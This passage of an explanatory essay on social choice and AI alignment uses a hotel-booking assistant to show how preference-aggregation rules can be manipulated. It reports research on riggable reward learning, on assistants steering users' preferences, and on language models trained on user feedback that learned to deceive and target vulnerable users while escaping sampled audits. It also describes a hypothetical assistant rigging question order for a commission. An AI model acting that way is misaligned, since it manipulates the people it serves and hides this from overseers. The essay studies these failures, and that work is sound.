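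They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, then takes the median of those estimates instead of the average. Suppose three people put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on quietness. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average jumps from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method also plans for the worst case within their margin of error. A labeller's potential gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, provided the comparisons cover the possibilities well.

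The method also assumes that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That may be roughly true of some features of a chatbot's answers, such as length and politeness. It is much less true of hotels, where quieter rooms tend to cost more.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) covers how to combine preferences and sets aside how to estimate them. It assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces a stream of choices between two options. A separate vote on each choice is then strategyproof, because it ignores how strongly people claim to feel. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single trained model can reproduce its results on average, or come as close as we like. Separate votes don't help three friends who need to choose one hotel out of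 four, because voting on each pair would bring back the cycle.

Random dictatorship can be arbitrarily bad for the group when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. If nine people slightly prefer X and one desperately needs Y, X wins nine times in ten. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in four sets of real judgements, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers.

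They also prove that ordinary training on pooled labels becomes strategyproof as labellers become perfectly consistent. This is compatible with the result of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who criticise methods that estimate each person's utilities and so let people exaggerate. When training pools the labels and nobody makes mistakes, each label is just one vote. The proof also assumes that the finished model chooses between two options at random, in proportion to their support. An assistant that always books the hotel with the highest score doesn't do this. Such scores rank hotels as the Borda rule does, so the friends again have the same reasons to lie.

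### Adding and hiding hotels

A hotel owner can influence the booking without knowing who the guests are or accessing their data. Suppose A's owner lists a second room, slightly worse than the first, so that every candidate ranking places it just below A. Under the Borda rule, A now scores 8, C 7 and B 6, so A wins what had been a three-way tie. B or C would likewise win with 8 if its owner added a near copy instead. The new room gives the original one extra point from every candidate ranking, while a rival gains a point only from rankings that place it above both rooms.

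When the website listed two identical rooms at A as tied, C won. So the second room helps A if the candidate rankings place one room slightly above the other, and C if they tie the two.

Nehring shows that someone can make any option win under the Borda rule by adding enough suitable options that nobody should choose, unless all voters prefer the same alternative to that option. For example, suppose a share p of the voters prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Now add n slightly worse versions of A, which A's supporters also prefer to B. A is certain to win once n + 1 is at least 1/p. If only a tenth of the voters prefer A, nine extra rooms are enough.

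Nehring's remedy is to give no weight to an option if every voter prefers some other option to it. But an option can then lose because it gained support. Suppose 52 per cent of the weight is on the ranking ABC, 20 per cent on BCA and 28 per cent on CBA. If we weight the options by their first places, as Nehring suggests, B wins. If the last group then moves B above C, everyone prefers B to C, so C gets no weight and A beats B by 52 to 48. Nehring argues that this is acceptable because the change also affects how much the comparison with C should count.

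A website can manipulate the result even more simply by hiding an option. If it hides B, the Borda scores are C 4, A 3 and S 2, so C wins. If it hides C, A wins, and if it hides A, B wins. The website can therefore make A, B or C win by hiding the hotel that beats its favourite.

The single closest ranking can be manipulated too. Suppose the person also compares the second room at A with the other hotels and makes the same choices as she did for the original room, but prefers the original room to the second. Her choices now contain two cycles, one for each room at A, and both include her preference for B over C. Reversing that preference breaks both cycles, while any other repair needs two reversals. The closest ranking therefore puts C first, then the two rooms at A, then B. Since this is now the only candidate, every rule would book C.

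If the assistant rescales utilities to the options listed, the owner of C can instead get C chosen by adding a dreadful hotel to the list. Option D from the discussion of averaging, worth −9 under u1 and 0 under the other two candidates, changed the choice under averaging from A to C. It also changes the maximin choice from S to C, because C's value under u1 rises from 0 to 0.90 and its lowest value is now 0.5, under u2.

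The manipulation works by finding an option that scores much lower than your own hotel under the candidate that rates your hotel lowest. Your hotel's low score under that candidate then looks trivial by comparison. A hotel worth −9 under u2 would do the same for A, and one worth −9 under u3 would do it for B.

A fixed scale protects averaging and maximin against D, but it doesn't fully protect minimax regret. In the earlier example with two hotels, X is worth 0.9 and Y 0.3 under the first candidate, while X is worth 0.1 and Y 0.2 under the second. The assistant books X, because its largest shortfall from the best option is only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for Y. Suppose a third hotel, Z, is added, worth 0 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. The largest shortfalls are then 0.9 for X, 0.8 for Y and 0.9 for Z, so the assistant switches to Y. Z changes the choice without being booked,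 because it raises X's shortfall under the second candidate from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Near copies in AI training

AI models often produce many versions of the same answer, so near copies can affect training without anyone intending it. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any learned score. They prove that the standard method for training reward models is not robust in this sense. This is unsurprising because the method ranks answers as the Borda rule does.

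Their alternative weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose answers are points in a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain three of its corners. The corner adjacent to both others has a weight of 0.25, and the others have 0.375 each. If we add a point very close to one of the corners with a weight of 0.375, the two points together have a weight of 0.42. The other weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights passes their test.

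The researchers also tested the effect of near copies on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, answers about romance had the highest average score, but after the researchers added near copies, answers about art did. The weighted method's scores barely changed. The test used one prompt, chosen to illustrate the problem, and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often near copies distort real training.

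The weights also depend on how we measure similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers using the method don't have to look for duplicates but do have to decide when two answers count as close. Two rooms in the same hotel may be nearly identical to a tourist but quite different to someone who uses a wheelchair.

The method works for noisy human choices because people pick each of two near copies about half the time. Candidate rankings aren't noisy in this way. If we split A's weight between its two rooms but every candidate ranking still places one room above the other, A wins the weighted Borda count with 0.625, against 0.25 each for B and C. The tie returns only if we also treat the two rooms as equally good.

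Exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can, however similar they are to the original.

### Adding candidates

The assistant's developers can edit its list of candidate rankings, but normally nobody outside the company can. Suppose the developers include a second copy of u2, perhaps because two teams described the same preferences in different words. B's average rises to 0.68, ahead of C at 0.50 and A at 0.48. B also wins under the Borda rule, with 8 points to C's 7 and A's 5. If the assistant draws one of the candidate rankings at random, B's chance of being chosen rises from a third to a half.

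The copy doesn't affect maximin, minimax regret or acting only where all candidates agree, because the results of these rules don't depend on how many times a candidate appears. But a single unusual candidate can change maximin's result. Suppose a fourth candidate assigns 0 to S and 0.2 to each of the other three hotels. Every hotel now has a lowest value of 0, so maximin no longer favours S. Averaging still selects A, and minimax regret still selects S unless someone rescales the new candidate to run from 0 to 1. Such a candidate is plausible, since the Bradley–Terry model fitted to the cycle also rates A, B and C equally.

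An outsider can change the list of candidate rankings indirectly by supplying a little information. Suppose the owner of A pays for an advertisement that shows A next to a shabby hostel, T, and the person clicks on A. The assistant can now rank T below A, but it has no information about how T compares with B or C. Six rankings of the four options are now tied as the closest to her choices.

| Order of A, B and C | Places where T can go | Closest rankings |
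|---|---|---|
| ABC | After A, after B or after C | 3 |
| CAB | After A or after B | 2 |
| BCA | After A | 1 |

She has said nothing new about A, B and C, but half of the rankings now put A first. Counting only the comparisons among A, B and C, A gets 8 Borda points, and B and C get 5 each. A gains because T has to go below A, so an order with A near the top has more places for T and produces more rankings. An assistant can avoid this by giving each order of the original three the same total weight, however many places T could take. But it would have to notice that T matters only because someone chose to show it to her.

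### The order of the questions

Asking the person protects her from most of these tricks, but whoever asks can manipulate the result through the questions. For example, the assistant might ask her to choose between two of the three hotels, drop the one she rejects, and then ask her to compare the winner with the third.

| First question | Her answer | Second question | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
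| A or B? | A | A or C? | C |
| B or C? | B | B or A? | A |
| C or A? | C | C or B? | B |

The hotel that the assistant saves for last always wins, so an assistant that earns a commission from B can get B chosen by asking about C and A first. The person answers every question truthfully, and the record seems to show that she made the decision.

The form of a question can affect the answer as much as the order in which questions are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites a classic finding on preference reversals that people may prefer one option in a direct choice but rate the other higher. An assistant could therefore make either option come out ahead by asking for a choice or a rating. People can be inconsistent in this way even if their preferences aren't cyclic.

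Sellers can influence her answers too. Because of the attraction effect described earlier, a slightly worse room at A may make her more likely to choose A, even if the assistant ignores that room and leaves the choice to her.

### Learning processes that a system can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while they are acting. In its main example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker or a doctor will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

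If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To define this, let h be a full record of what the system did and saw, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the record supports, weighted by their probabilities. Learning is unriggable if the expected result,

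Σ P(h | π) e(h),

is the same for every policy π the system could follow. The assistant that chooses the order of its questions fails this test, since it can make the result A, B or C.

A riggable system may choose one action even when another is better according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother has a penalty of 1. The child still asks her, because a reward of 9 for banking beats a reward of 1 for medicine. But asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever career turned out to be right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal system with an unriggable learning process never makes such a choice, while every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

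Such a system may also avoid asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The system never asks, stays undecided between the two goals, and goes straight for the money. This is worth 4.9 by the system's own measure, but −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given. An assistant with a commission from B would have a similar reason not to ask someone who was certain to say C.

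A system can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change.

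A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the system can't change the goal it is learning, by using a counterfactual. For example, a system told to pursue the goal that someone will write on a note in an hour has a reason to write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it is told instead to pursue the goal that the person would have written had the system been switched off. Similarly, an assistant choosing a hotel could aim for the one the person would have picked from an alphabetical list without its help.

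The drawback is that the assistant must then estimate something that never happens, and its designers must specify the counterfactual exactly in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for the case for asking, which depends on letting the person correct the assistant as it goes along.

### When the assistant can change what she wants

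A person's preferences themselves may change permanently, not only the answers she gives today. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first, so the first recommendation is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

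The four-option example has the same problem. Suppose the three candidates are equally probable and the assistant's developers reward it for how much the person likes her booking afterwards. As before, booking A is worth 0.63 on average, and booking whatever she names is worth 1. Persuading her that u1 is how she feels and then booking A is also worth 1. The assistant gets the same reward for finding out what she wants as for deciding it for her, so the developers can't rely on the reward to stop it from deciding for her. Maximin gives it a stronger incentive to settle her preferences, because doing so raises the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 1.

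One remedy is to judge everything by her initial preferences, so that in the example the assistant gains nothing by persuading her. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a system that holds them to their old views can do harm. For example, if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one.

A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also make them miserable for the sake of an old ambition. Derek, a character the paper borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

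Planning only one step ahead prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. A system that plans this way has no reason to convert Bob, because the first recommendation is unpleasant for him. But it will use misleading headlines, because they get clicks immediately and lose the reader's trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either gives the system some reason to exert undesirable influence or makes it too cautious to be useful. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This is the rule of acting only where all candidates agree, with the person's possible future selves added as candidates. It has the same weakness, since the only policy it allows in Bob's case is doing nothing.

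There is evidence that AI systems can learn to influence people in this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

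AI systems can also influence real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, sometimes told it to use manipulative techniques, and compared its conversations with one-sided information cards. The model could change both what participants believed and what they did. The number of manipulative techniques it used did not consistently predict its success, so counting suspicious phrases does not reliably measure its influence.

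A smaller effect may come from using an assistant every day. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it knew anything about them. These are attitudes to the chatbot, not preferences about what it recommends, but someone who comes to trust an assistant may also become easier to steer.

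### What the defences give up

Fixing the scale and the list in advance, the remedy for circular exchanges, also prevents most manipulation of the options. If the assistant uses a list of every hotel in the city on 1 January, adding D or a second room at A in June changes nothing. But the owner of A could add rooms in December, and the assistant would need some way to score a good hotel that opened in March. If it adds new hotels to the list without letting them change the scores of old ones, averaging and maximin work normally, but the Borda rule does not, because it scores each hotel only by comparing it with the others on the list.

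The assistant can also fix the order of its questions in advance, or draw it at random. A fixed order stops the assistant from steering her but still favours whichever hotel comes last. A random order gives each hotel in the cycle an equal chance, so her choice is in effect a lottery she doesn't know about. Showing her all three hotels at once avoids both problems. But with thirty hotels she will probably look at only the first few, so the order of the list matters as much as the order of the questions did.

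An assistant can change a person's preferences under any fixed list. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift them, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. The limit would allow an assistant to mention a hotel the person had never considered, but not to wear them down over a month. Developers would still have to choose the baseline and a way to measure how far preferences have moved. If the limit covers only a short period, many small shifts could still add up to a large one.

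In the table, the assistant scores the full list once unless otherwise noted. The last column describes how the assistant could change the person or how it could benefit from doing so. Any numbers there come from the four-option example.

| Rule | False reports by several people | Added or hidden options | Added candidates | Changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single closest ranking | Yes | Yes | Only if the new one fits at least as well | A few steered choices can decide a near-tie |
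| Acting only where all agree | One person can block any agreement | No, for pairs already on the list | Copies no, one dissenter yes | Steering can create agreement, unless her earlier preferences still count |
| Random candidate | No | Hiding a favourite changes the draw | Yes, copies improve a hotel's chances | Steering can remove candidates from the draw |
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes, hiding one hotel can decide the winner | Yes | Steering can remove candidates from the vote |
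| Borda rule | Yes | Yes, one near copy is enough | Yes | Steering can remove candidates from the count |
| Average | Yes, by exaggerating | Only if the scale changes with the list | Yes | Steering raises the best average from 0.63 to 1 |
| Maximin | Yes, one low rating can sink an option | Only if the scale changes with the list | Copies no, one unusual candidate yes | Steering raises the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 1 |
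| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes, even on a fixed scale | Copies no, one unusual candidate yes | Steering cuts the largest shortfall from 0.6 to 0 |
| Asking the person | Not if only she answers | Yes, through what she sees | No | The order and wording of questions can decide her answer |
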